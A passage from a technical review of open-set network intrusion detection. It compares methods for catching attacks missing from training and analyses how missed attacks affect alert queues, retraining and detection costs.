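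Cruz and colleagues then scored each classifier as $w$ times its accuracy on unknown records plus $1-w$ times its accuracy on known ones, and varied $w$. The ordinary SVM was slightly better at $w = 0$, but the W-SVM was ahead once $w$ reached 0.07. This means the W-SVM's lead on unknown records must be at least 0.93/0.07, or about 13, times as large as the ordinary SVM's lead on known ones. Whether the gain on unknown records justifies the loss on known ones depends on how harmful a missed attack is. The weighted accuracy also counts a new attack labelled benign the same as one labelled as another attack, though only the benign label suppresses the alarm.

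Souza and colleagues used a different kind of region in their energy-based flow classifier. (This energy is not the same as the energy score for neural networks.) They divide each feature into 30 ranges and, for each class, estimate how typical each value is and how typical each pair of values is. The energy of a flow in class $s$ is

$$H_s = -\sum_{i} h_{s,i}(a_i) - \sum_{i<j} e_{s,ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

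where $a_i$ is the range that feature $i$ falls in, $h_{s,i}$ measures how well that value fits the class, and $e_{s,ij}$ measures how well two values fit it together. A typical flow has a low energy. To classify a flow, the method finds the class with the lowest energy and compares that energy with the 95th percentile for the class's own training flows. If the energy is higher, the label is "suspicious".

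That cutoff sets a minimum false-alarm rate, because the 5% of benign training flows with energies above it will be labelled either suspicious or as an attack. Other benign flows also trigger an alarm if an attack class fits them better. In the test without withheld classes, the F1 score on benign traffic was 0.949, so the classifier may have flagged up to about 10% of it, compared with 1% for Zaro's detectors.

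The method was tested on CIC-IDS2017 with one attack class at a time withheld from training. For nearly every class, it labelled most of the unseen flows suspicious, including about 80% for the slow DoS tools slowloris and Slowhttptest. It failed almost completely on botnet traffic, port scans and web attacks, which most of the closed-set classifiers also struggled with. Souza and colleagues explain that these attacks operate at the application layer and can't be detected without inspecting the packets' content. But when those classes were included in training, the method had an F1 of 0.969 on port scans and a recall of about 0.90 on botnet traffic and web attacks. The flow features can therefore distinguish these attacks without the packets' content, but the regions fitted to the other classes were too loose to exclude them.

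The choice of features changed which attacks the method found. In another experiment, Souza and colleagues used 256 packet-header features prepared by the developers of OCN, a rival neural network. With these features, the energy-based method separated botnet traffic from known traffic almost perfectly (AUROC 0.992) but did much worse on slowloris (0.693). Averaged over six withheld attacks, the AUROC was 0.938 for OCN, 0.859 for the energy-based method and 0.397 for softmax rejection, which was worse than guessing.

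### Prediction sets that can be empty

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, replace the single label with a set of labels. The set can contain one class, several classes if more than one fits, or none, in which case the method abstains.

Their method, BCOPS, needs labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test data. It decides whether to include each class $k$ as follows:

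1. Split the training data and the test data into two halves.
2. On one half, train a classifier to distinguish examples of class $k$ from the unlabelled test data.
3. Use it to score the test inputs in the other half, along with the examples of class $k$ in that half.
4. Include class $k$ for a test input unless the input's score is among the lowest share $\alpha$ of the scores for class $k$.

With $\alpha$ at 1% and 999 benign examples for comparison, the set excludes "benign" only if fewer than nine of those examples score no higher than the input. If the known classes have the same distributions in the test data as in training, the set contains the correct class of an input from a known class with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the shape of those distributions. The method does not guarantee an empty set for an input from a new class.

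The classifier in the second step estimates

$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

where $f_k$ is the density of class $k$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ is the density of the test data. If the test data contains a cluster of new attacks, $f_{\text{test}}$ is high there while every $f_k$ is low, so no class gets a high score.

Guan and Tibshirani showed why the unlabelled data matters by simulating two classes with ten features, of which only the first separated the classes. Outliers differed from both classes in the second feature. A method that compared only the known classes abstained on 20% of the outliers, because the second feature did not help separate those classes. A method that fitted a density to each class abstained on 46%, but gave a single correct label to only 57% of the known inputs, because the other nine features made the classes harder to tell apart. BCOPS, which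 also used the unlabelled data, abstained on 84% of the outliers and labelled 95% of the known inputs correctly.

BCOPS was also tested on KDD'99. The training data contained normal connections and two kinds of flood attack, smurf and neptune. All other intrusions appeared only in the test data. An ordinary random forest correctly labelled 99.999% of the known records but called more than half of the unseen intrusions normal. BCOPS abstained on 97.3% of the unseen intrusions, and its set of possible labels included the correct one for 99.94% of normal connections.

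No other method discussed here has both such a high detection rate and so few false alarms, but the test conditions were favourable. The unlabelled data already contained nearly 9,000 of the new intrusions, 3.5% of the test set, and Guan and Tibshirani also used that data to choose $\alpha$. An operator could apply the method to a day's traffic once it has been collected, but the second step would have very little to learn from if a new attack produced only a few flows.

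The method can also reject harmless flows if today's benign traffic differs from the training data, because the classifier in the second step can learn that difference. The KDD'99 test avoided this by assigning normal connections to the training and test sets at random. Guan and Tibshirani list robustness to small changes within the known classes as future work.

### Modelling the network's internal features

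A neural network's hidden layers turn the input into a list of internal features before the network produces its final scores. SAFE-NID, a safeguard by Matejek and colleagues, tests whether those features are typical of the class the network chose. It does not need unlabelled examples of the new attack.

They first train a transformer to label packets as benign or attack. They then record the features in one hidden layer for the training packets, and fit one density model to the benign packets and another to the attacks. The models are normalizing flows, which have nothing to do with network flows. Each is a chain of reversible transformations that turns the complicated distribution of the features $h$ into a standard normal distribution. If the whole chain is $g$, the log density of the original features is

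$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(h)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right|$$

The first term measures how typical the transformed features are, and the second corrects for how the transformation stretches and squeezes space. When the transformer labels a new packet benign, the safeguard computes the packet's density under the benign model and marks it as unfamiliar if the density is low.

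The table gives the AUROC for separating withheld attack packets from familiar traffic. The figure in brackets is the share of withheld attack packets detected when the threshold also rejects 5% of familiar packets. The Gaussian model is a simpler alternative that measures a packet's distance from the average features of its predicted class.

| Classifier and density model | FTP password guessing | Infiltration | SSH password guessing |
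|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normalizing flows | 0.994 (100%) | 0.967 (77.9%) | 0.990 (100%) |
| Transformer, Gaussian | 0.995 (100%) | 0.955 (71.3%) | 0.982 (94.9%) |
| Convolutional network, normalizing flows | 0.806 (4.5%) | 0.964 (77.1%) | 0.709 (11.2%) |
| Fully connected network, normalizing flows | 0.864 (6.9%) | 0.882 (30.4%) | 0.912 (30.8%) |

The AUROC of over 0.97 reported in the abstract is an average, and the figure is lower for infiltration. The improvement over the transformer's own probabilities is still very large, so its internal features contain evidence of novelty that is missing from its output. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of density model. With a convolutional network, the same safeguard missed at least 88% of the password-guessing packets at the 5% threshold.

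These results probably overstate how well the safeguard would do against an unknown attack. Matejek and colleagues report the hidden layer that worked best for each network, and for the transformer that layer differed between infiltration and password guessing. An operator could not pick the best layer without examples of the attack. Matejek and colleagues tested only three of the fourteen attack types, and left out Heartbleed and botnet traffic, which their convolutional network had also mostly missed.

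The 5% threshold makes a comparison with Zaro's results difficult. An AUROC of 0.9936 for FTP password guessing means that, on average, 0.64% of familiar packets look stranger than an attack packet. At most 64% of attack packets can therefore have more than 1% of familiar packets above them, so a threshold that flags 1% of familiar packets would catch at least 36% of the attack packets. The same calculation gives a minimum of only about 1% for SSH password guessing and no minimum above zero for infiltration. The actual rates could be much higher.

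A packet can also be unfamiliar without being an attack. When Matejek and colleagues trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC-IDS2017, the safeguard marked 73% of the test packets as unfamiliar at the 5% threshold, and half of all the test packets were benign. This result can warn operators that the detector no longer suits the network, but it does not show which packets are malicious.

The safeguard takes about 33 to 40 microseconds per packet. The transformer takes 2,418 microseconds, so it can process about 410 packets per second one at a time. The convolutional network is 14 times faster than the transformer, but the safeguard is much less reliable with it.

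### Detectors trained only on benign traffic

A detector that never trains on attacks cannot become too specialised in the known ones. It learns what benign traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates from it. Zaro tested two such detectors on CIC-IDS2017. The first was the isolation forest, which splits the data at random. The second was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each flow's 82 features into 16 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. It should reconstruct flows less accurately when they are unlike those in training, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score.

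At a 1% false-positive rate, the isolation forest detected 10.5% of attack flows and the autoencoder 4.6%, averaged over the six families. Neither detected any brute-force or web attack flows. Their average AUROCs were much better, at 0.88 and 0.90. The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.959 on DDoS traffic but detected only 0.6% of it.

Zaro attributes missed attacks to the long tail of benign traffic. Suppose that 97% of benign flows have anomaly scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the other 3% have scores spread evenly between 5 and 20. To flag only 1% of benign flows, the operator must set the threshold at 15, because a third of the high-scoring group lies above it. Attack flows with a score of 10 score higher than 98% of benign flows, so the AUROC is 0.98, but they raise no alarm. Without the high-scoring benign flows, the threshold would be about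 2.3 and the detector would easily catch the attack.

Cruz and colleagues say these detectors have high false-positive rates because they mistake unusual events for intrusions, including harmless anomalies such as those caused by system reconfigurations. Training on known attacks can help because the detector learns which kinds of unusual behaviour to ignore. This may be why Zaro's random forest detected 76% of withheld attacks on average at the same false-positive rate.

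Benign-only detectors can still complement supervised ones. If an operator ran the isolation forest alongside XGBoost and raised an alarm whenever either flagged a flow, the pair would catch at least 61% of withheld port scans, whereas XGBoost alone catches 10%. The average detection rate over the six families would rise from 40% with XGBoost alone to at least 49% with both. However, the false-positive rate could double to 2%, and Zaro did not test the combination.

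### Open-set results from 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods train the network to make unknown inputs easier to separate from known ones. *RPM-NET* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each known class a "reciprocal point", which represents what the class is not. Training pushes the examples of a class away from its point, towards the edge of the feature space, and leaves the centre open for unknown inputs. The method labels an input unknown if it is not far enough from any of the reciprocal points.

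The new method separated unknown from known flows with an AUROC of 0.960 on CIC-IDS2017, where the known classes were benign traffic and four attacks and the unknown classes were four other attacks. Softmax rejection scored 0.707. The EVM, an older method based on extreme values, also scored 0.960 but classified the known traffic much less accurately. On UNSW-NB15, the new method scored 0.868, the EVM 0.830 and softmax 0.787. Zhang and colleagues also tried an extra training objective that draws the members of each class together and moves the classes apart, which raised the AUROC to 0.974 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.885 on UNSW-NB15. They report no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so these figures do not show how many new attacks an operator would catch.

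*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a similar strategy. A contrastive loss trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The paper's method, CLOSR, separated unknown from known traffic better than every other method tested, but it was less accurate on known classes. Its false-positive rate there was 0.53%, compared with 0.07% for a Siamese network, which learns by comparing pairs of inputs. The score for unknown traffic again covers all thresholds at once.

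Separating the known classes more strongly does not always help a classifier detect unknown ones. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) tested classifiers that identify applications from encrypted traffic, with some applications left out of training. One rule rejected flows that were far from every class's prototype, a point that represents the class in the feature space. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known flows, this rule wrongly accepted 34% of unknown flows, while softmax rejection accepted 61%. The two rules' AUROCs differed by less than the variation between training runs, so comparing only AUROCs would have missed most of the practical difference.

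In the same experiments, removing the training objectives meant to organise the feature space by distance reduced the share of unknown flows accepted from 34% to 25%. Variants with more clearly separated known classes were worse at rejecting unknown applications, with a correlation of −0.88 between class separation and AUROC. A network that packs the known classes tightly may also pull unfamiliar flows into them. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect with their extra objective, so the effect may depend on the data or the rest of the method. Applications also differ from attacks, and neither experiment tested both.

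The highest rejection rates come from Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, who used three datasets from industrial control systems and withheld half of the classes in each at random. Their method adds random noise to the weights of a trained network several times and measures how much the average prediction moves:

$$\text{shift} = \lVert \operatorname{logit}(\bar{p}) - \operatorname{logit}(p) \rVert$$

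Here $p$ is the original network's list of class probabilities, $\bar{p}$ is the average of the lists from the noisy copies, and logit converts probabilities to log odds. A small value marks an input as unknown. Zhao and colleagues argue that noise shifts the predictions for known inputs in a consistent way, while its effects on unknown inputs tend to cancel out.

The method then treats the rejected inputs as examples of an "unknown" class. It trains two additional classifiers on them, one after the other, to find more unknown inputs among those it initially accepted.

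In the table, the first figure is the percentage of unknown records rejected and the second is the percentage of known records labelled correctly. The second figure is the operating point, which matters because a method can reject every unknown record by rejecting nearly everything.

| Method | SCADA | GAS | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 79.7 / 55.7 | 53.7 / 86.5 | 48.7 / 84.0 |
| GradBP-1 | 93.8 / 63.3 | 34.0 / 80.8 | 99.8 / 99.4 |
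| OVRN-CD | 99.9 / 99.9 | 16.4 / 96.4 | 81.0 / 52.6 |
| MGPL | 53.4 / 72.4 | 81.9 / 93.1 | 99.0 / 70.5 |
| PostMax | 100.0 / 32.0 | 31.2 / 77.1 | 97.9 / 32.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100.0 / 99.9 | 88.7 / 99.0 | 100.0 / 99.2 |

Zhao and colleagues' method rejected 88.7% of unknown records on the GAS dataset while mislabelling or rejecting at most 1% of known ones. The other methods were much less consistent across datasets. OVRN-CD, for example, was nearly perfect on SCADA but rejected only 16% of unknown records on GAS. Success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another network.

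The new method also had help that an operator would not have. Zhao and colleagues included one fifth of the records from the unknown classes in the validation data they used to choose the noise level and the rejection threshold. The two extra classifiers, like BCOPS, learned from unlabelled test data that already contained the unknown classes. These classifiers made a large difference on two of the datasets, raising overall accuracy from 72% with the noise test alone to 99.96% on SCADA, and from 73% to 95% on GAS.

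## What does the error do to an intrusion-detection pipeline?

Usually nobody reviews an attack labelled benign, whereas an attack given the wrong attack label still reaches an analyst, who can correct it. If the operator retrains on stored traffic, the missed attack may also enter the training data labelled as benign. This probably makes the next detector worse at catching that kind of attack, though the evidence comes from related settings.

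### From capture to the alert queue

Suppose someone starts guessing passwords on a server, and the detector's training data contains no password guessing. A sensor copies the packets, a program such as CICFlowMeter turns each connection into a flow record, and the classifier scores the record. All traffic goes through these steps, and what happens next depends on the classifier's label.

Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys the software these teams use to handle alerts. The software filters out likely false alarms, ranks the rest, joins related alerts into incidents and helps analysts interpret them. It works only on existing alerts, so it can't recover a flow that the classifier labelled benign.

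If the classifier labels the password guessing "port scan", an analyst still has an alert to investigate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a test environment where AI agents investigating an alert can search the activity around it across machines and over time. With that kind of search, an investigator could start from the supposed port scan and find the failed logins. The wrong label can still do harm. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts write blanket suppression rules and skim the queue by severity, so they might never properly examine an attack labeled as something common and minor.

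When the classifier labels an attack benign, analysts get no alert from which to start an investigation. The attack may still be discovered through another security tool, a threat hunter, a user's complaint, or a later step of the same intrusion that resembles a known attack.

Some systems discard traffic even earlier to save computing time. In *VPID* (2026), a decision tree removes sessions that match obvious patterns of normal traffic, and a slower classifier analyses the content of the rest. If a new attack looks normal in the summary data the tree uses, the tree can remove it before the slower classifier analyses it.

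### One classifier or two stages

A flat classifier chooses between benign and all the attack types in one step, while a hierarchical one first decides whether traffic is benign or an attack and then names the attack. *Hierarchical Classification for Intrusion Detection System* (Uddin, Aryal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs on known attacks only, using ten algorithms and ten datasets. Its hierarchy had three levels, with the attack named in two steps, first by family and then by exact type.

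The hierarchical and flat classifiers had nearly the same overall scores, but the flat ones labelled more attacks benign. On CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of DDoS attacks, accuracy was 94.4% for the hierarchy and 93.3% for the flat classifier. Uddin and colleagues list nine attack types in this dataset with large differences in misses, and across these the hierarchy labelled 116 attacks benign and the flat classifier 572. The flat classifiers probably missed more attacks because they split the attack probability among many types.

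The hierarchy also raised more false alarms on most of the datasets, so part of its advantage may come simply from labeling more traffic as attacks. The gain on CIC-DDoS2019 is more convincing because false alarms did not increase there. The advantage is less clear for attacks missing from training, since using only two classes helped Zaro's random forest but hurt XGBoost.

A hierarchy also makes the benign-or-attack decision final, because an attack labeled benign at the top level never reaches the levels that would identify its type. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) therefore tunes the first stage of its two-stage detector for high recall. Uddin and colleagues argue that a hierarchy is easier to adapt to new attacks, since the operator can retrain just the classifier for the affected family. But this only helps if the top level already flags the new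 attack.

A different design puts a novelty check first. Miyazawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed it for MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol for connected devices. A one-class model learns what known traffic looks like, and the system blocks anything that deviates strongly from it. A multiclass classifier then sorts the remaining traffic into benign and the known attacks.

Miyazawa and Matsuzaki (2026) applied this design to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *未知の攻撃に対する2段階分類侵入検知モデルの汎用性検証* (roughly, "testing the generality of a two-stage intrusion detection model for unknown attacks"). They used an isolation forest for the novelty check and a decision tree for the sorting. The system's overall performance depended largely on the isolation forest.

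Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If the novelty check rejects a share $r$ of a new attack's flows, and the decision tree labels a share $m$ of the rest benign, the benign misattribution rate is

$$(1 - r)\,m$$

When $r$ is 10% and $m$ is 60%, the rate is 54%. Raising $r$ to 90% with $m$ unchanged cuts it to 6%. The tree can't restore known traffic that the novelty check has wrongly rejected.

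Miyazawa and Matsuzaki also tried extra features, including totals over time windows. These created a trade-off between detecting unknown attacks and correctly labeling known ones, and the effect depended on which attack was unknown.

### When missed attacks become training data

Whether a missed attack gets into the next training set depends on what the operator stores. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, analysts add or correct labels on a dashboard, and the models retrain when their accuracy on those labels drops below 90%. An attack that nobody notices adds no label, so it doesn't contaminate the training data, but it also can't lower the measured accuracy and trigger retraining.

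Storing all unflagged traffic as benign is riskier. Detectors that train on their own labels do nearly the same thing. *Enhancing Autonomous Online Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one such detector, AOC-IDS, fell from about 90% at the fifth batch of incoming traffic to about 75% at the fiftieth. The paper attributes the fall to wrong labels, which stay in the training set permanently. This is direct evidence that a detector's own errors can build up, but accuracy counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

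Malware-detection researchers call the same problem self-poisoning. According to *LFreeDA* (2025), errors can spread quickly when the data changes a lot. *ADAPT* (2025) states that malware changes more often than harmless software. If that also holds for network attacks, a detector's wrong labels would more often be attacks labelled benign than benign traffic labelled as attacks.

Nkashama, Masakuna Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, tested how attacks hidden in supposedly benign training data affect anomaly detectors. They trained detectors on benign traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 mixed with a growing share of attacks. An autoencoder's recall fell from 59.5% with clean data to 45.9% with 5% attacks and 26.6% with 12%, presumably because it had learned to reconstruct attacks too. The researchers used labelled data to choose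 a new threshold for each detector, so the threshold can't explain the loss. On NSL-KDD, an autoencoder's recall fell less, from 93.2% to 83.1%.

These were anomaly detectors, not closed-set classifiers, and 12% is far more contamination than a single quiet attack would cause. For example, three hundred missed flows among a million benign ones are 0.03%. For the missed attack, though, the overall share may matter less than the fact that all its stored examples are labeled benign.

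An experiment with images comes closer to that situation. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) trained classifiers on data in which one class had no label of its own and its images carried another class's label. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers gave that label to 93.4% of new images from the hidden class. Without the mislabelled examples, a classifier would have divided those images among the nine known labels, an average of 11% each. Accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, against 93.5% for ordinary classifiers, so a test on known classes would hardly have revealed the problem.

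Password-guessing flows stored as benign would probably teach the next detector to accept password guessing, but the size of the effect is much less certain. In the image experiment, the hidden class was as large as any known class, whereas a few hundred flows among a million might have little effect. None of these experiments stores a network classifier's own missed attacks as benign and then measures how well its successor detects the same attack.

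The error may also skew the threshold, since operators often set it on traffic they believe to be benign. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminates only the training data and uses clean data to choose the threshold. The paper notes that this may be optimistic, because in practice the same errors can spread beyond the training data.

Even correct labels don't guarantee that retraining helps. *STRAL* (Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that screens existing alerts and is updated with the true labels of selected ones. On one stream, updating raised recall for important alerts from 36.1% to 40.3%, but it also raised false positives by 151%. The updated classifier missed 40.1% of the important alerts that the original had caught. Recall still rose because it caught 3,000 others that the original had missed. Each update used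 only the latest batch of labels, which may be why the classifier stopped catching some alerts it had caught before.

The system chose half of the alerts for labelling from those closest to the threshold and half from those with the highest scores. A similar rule for flows would almost never select an attack that the detector confidently labels benign.

### The alert budget

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day. If a new attack adds 500 flows and the detector catches 40.2% of them, which is XGBoost's average for withheld families in Zaro's 2017 data, it flags 201 and misses 299.

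The queue then holds 10,201 alerts, of which about 2% are real. At one minute each, checking them all would take 170 hours. The false-positive rates that Zaro measured on later traffic would produce 14,000 to 16,000 false alarms a day.

A stricter threshold shortens the queue but can only reduce the number of attacks caught. Ndichu and Ozawa set their alert screener's threshold to aim for 1,000 false positives per million negative events, or 0.1%. Zaro reports no detection rates at that false-positive rate, so the number of attack flows left in the smaller queue is unknown.

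The figure of 201 flagged flows is also an average over very different attacks. Based on its detection rate for each attack family, the same XGBoost detector would flag all 500 flows if the attack were a DDoS, about 49 if it were a port scan and 21 if it were password guessing.

Real alert queues can be far worse. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts in a working security operations centre. Ndichu and colleagues quote their finding that only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks.

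### When a few caught flows are enough

An analyst doesn't need all 500 flows to discover the attack. If the detector flagged each flow independently with probability $d$, the chance of at least one alert from $n$ flows would be

$$1 - (1 - d)^n$$

With $d$ at only 1% and $n$ at 500, the formula gives 99.3%. However, flows from one attack tool resemble each other, so a detector tends to flag most of them or hardly any, as Zaro's FT-Transformer did with botnet traffic. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of detecting repetitive attacks.

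Real alerts also have to stand out from false ones. At $d$ = 1%, the detector flags the attack no more often than it flags benign traffic, and the attack's five alerts sit among 10,000 false ones. Grouping alerts by machine can help a lot. Suppose the false alerts are spread over 5,000 machines, two on each. If all 201 real alerts come from one machine, it has about a hundred times as many alerts as any other, but if they come from 201 machines, each has only one extra alert and the pattern is easy to miss.

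False alarms aren't spread evenly in practice. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security staff, who attributed most false positives to benign triggers, meaning alarms with a legitimate explanation in that organisation. A backup server could plausibly set off hundreds of them, so a high count on one machine doesn't prove an attack.

El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that evidence of an attack campaign is often scattered across many flows and machines over minutes to days. Once an analyst has one good alert, searching the stored records can turn up the unflagged flows. This works best for long attacks from few sources where the serious damage comes late, and works badly when an attack needs only a few flows. Zaro's 2017 data had only 104 web-attack flows after cleaning, and a single successful exploit may be enough for the attacker. A few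 alerts also help little if the system blocks flows automatically and no analyst follows up, because every unflagged flow still gets through.

### What the misses cost

Alalawi put a price on these errors for the NSL-KDD test file, with its new attack types. If a missed attack costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per record is

$$\frac{r \times \text{missed attacks} + \text{false alarms}}{\text{all records}}$$

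If a miss costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, a detector with accurate probabilities should flag a record with attack probability $p$ when the expected cost of a miss, $rp$, is at least that of a false alarm, $1-p$. This gives a threshold of $1/(1+r)$, or about 0.09 when $r = 10$. Alalawi calls this the nominal threshold. The table shows the costs for XGBoost. Its last row is calculated from the share of benign records in the file, about 43%.

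| Policy | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities, threshold 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 3.93 |
| Raw probabilities, nominal threshold | 0.88 | 1.65 | 3.09 |
| Raw probabilities, tuned threshold | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Recalibrated probabilities, nominal threshold | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Flag every record | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

When a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, using the raw probabilities at their nominal threshold produces almost four times as much weighted error as flagging everything. Judging by the weighted error at a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed about a third of the attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 helped only a little, because XGBoost gave many of the missed attacks a very low attack probability.

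Tuning the threshold cut the cost to 0.13, and recalibrating the probabilities did no better. Alalawi concludes that most of the reduction comes from setting the threshold correctly. But both methods used 5,636 labelled records from the test file, and an operator facing a new attack wouldn't have such records.

The tuned threshold also seems to flag a lot of benign traffic. Its cost hardly changes when the weight on a miss rises from five to twenty, so false alarms must account for nearly all of that cost. If they accounted for the full 0.13, the detector would be flagging about 30% of the benign records, which make up 43% of all records. Allowing for rounding and a few misses, the figure is still roughly a quarter.

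Flagging a quarter of the benign traffic is worthwhile only because 57% of the test records are attacks. In the network with a million benign flows and 500 attack flows a day, it would produce 250,000 false alarms. If one missed attack flow is as bad as ten false alarms, missing all 500 is only as bad as 5,000 false alarms. Even the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be worse than no detector, because its 10,000 false alarms and 299 misses are together as bad as 12,990 false alarms. It is worth running only if catching the other 201 flows justifies at least 10,000 false alarms, or about 50 per flow. That could easily be true if those flows expose a serious break-in, so the value of an alert depends heavily on whether it leads to the rest of the campaign.

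### Scores that hide the misses

An operator who tests a detector only on known attacks will not see this error. All four of Zaro's detectors caught nearly every known attack, but two of them missed about three quarters of the withheld attacks.

Robustness scores can mislead in the same way. They measure how many known attacks a detector still catches after small changes to their features, and some researchers use these altered attacks as a substitute for new ones. Zaro planned to do this too, and added withheld attack families only to check the altered attacks. The two sets of results did not match, and that mismatch became the subject of the paper.

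The table compares the lowest detection rate under any of the small changes with the average detection rate for withheld families in CIC-IDS2017, both at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Altered known attacks (%) | Withheld families (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 | 59.5 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 | 25.8 | 65.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 | 71.8 |

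An altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, but flows from a new family may lie far from any known attack. The gap was positive for every detector in every training run. It is partly due to DoS and DDoS flows dominating the first column, but it is still 23 to 66 points when each family in that column has equal weight. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gap was 16 to 68 points.

Robustness and detection of withheld families both ranked the two tree detectors above the two neural networks. But robustness could not separate the random forest from XGBoost, and it ranked the two networks in the wrong order. Measuring detection of withheld families directly takes little compute for detectors of this size. Zaro's main experiment, which ran each of the four detectors five times, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor.

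## What is gained by training on rare classes?

Training on a rare class helps most when the detector would otherwise label its attacks benign and each miss does serious harm. The rarity of a class is a poor guide to how much training on it will help. In experiments on a gas pipeline, adding a category of attacks to the training data raised recall on that category by between 0 and 96 percentage points, and usually had little effect on other categories. Oversampling and other easier substitutes can improve a detector, but there is little evidence that they can replace examples of the missing attack.

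### Gain, frequency and cost

The gain from an attack class $k$ is the detector's recall on that class after training on it, minus its recall after training without it. Multiplying the gain by the number of flows expected from the class, $n_k$, and the cost of missing one flow, $c_k$, gives the loss that training avoids:

$$G_k = R_k^{\text{trained}} - R_k^{\text{withheld}}, \qquad V_k = n_k\,c_k\,G_k$$

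Suppose an operator has time to label one more class of attack. Port scans produce 100,000 flows a month, missing one flow is as bad as one false alarm, and training on the class would raise recall from 90% to 95%. Database theft produces 50 flows a month, missing one flow is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and training on the class would raise recall from 20% to 80%.

- Port scans: 100,000 × 1 × 0.05 = 5,000
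- Database theft: 50 × 1,000 × 0.60 = 30,000

The rare class is worth six times as much. It remains the better choice as long as missing one of its flows costs more than about 167 false alarms. (A fixed cost per flow is a simplification, since a few caught flows can expose a whole attack.)

Training on a class can also add false alarms, which reduce the benefit. On a network with a million benign flows a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate adds 30,000 false alarms a month, enough to cancel the benefit in this example. When Sarhan and colleagues' random forest trained on Fuzzers, its false-positive rate rose by more than 0.1 points.

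Zaro's detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they were trained on, so the gain from training on a family is roughly 100 minus the detection rate when that family is withheld. For brute force, the gain is 43 points for the random forest, 96 for XGBoost and 98 or more for the two neural networks. For DDoS, it is zero for all four. This estimate is less reliable for small families because the 99.9% figure is for all attack flows combined. The FT-Transformer missed about 13 of 14,642 attack flows per run, and if all of those were web attacks, it caught only 19 of the 32 web attacks in the test set.

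The gains don't seem to come from testing on near-copies of the training flows. When Zaro tested on later traffic, detection of known attacks fell only to 99.5% for the random forest, 99.8% for XGBoost and 96.2% for the 1D-CNN. Detection of withheld families fell further, so the average gains grew slightly.

### Attacks on a gas pipeline

Kus and colleagues measured both halves of the formula for a small industrial system, in which a controller uses a sensor, a pump and a valve to regulate the pressure in a gas pipeline. The dataset has 274,628 packets, about 22% of them from attacks, and its 35 attack types fall into seven categories.

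| Category | Attack types | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naive response injection | 4 | Sends false sensor readings |
| 2. Complex response injection | 7 | Sends false readings in more elaborate ways |
| 3. State command injection | 5 | Sends commands that change a device's state |
| 4. Parameter command injection | 12 | Changes settings such as the target pressure |
| 5. Function code injection | 3 | Sends kinds of command that normal operation never uses |
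| 6. Denial of service | 1 | Overloads a device with invalid messages |
| 7. Reconnaissance | 3 | Scans for devices and their functions |

Two experiments tested three published detectors: a random forest, an SVM and a BLSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions. In the first, each detector trained on all attack categories but one. In the second, it trained on benign traffic and only one attack category. Both experiments were then repeated with individual attack types instead of categories.

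The largest loss from leaving a category out of training was in category 4, where the random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. The BLSTM's recall on category 3 fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Categories 1, 2 and 7 mostly had smaller losses, between 16 and 52 points. Leaving out category 5 hardly changed recall for the random forest, which still caught 100%, or the BLSTM, which caught 99.9%. The SVM caught only 54.1%, so the gain from training on category 5 depended on the detector.

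Withholding a category from training had little effect on recall for the others. The random forest's recall on category 6 was 96.7% with full training, 97.3% without category 2 and 95.0% without category 4. The BLSTM was less stable, and its recall on category 3 fell by nearly 10 percentage points without category 2. For most classes, though, leaving the effect on other known attacks out of the formula adds little error.

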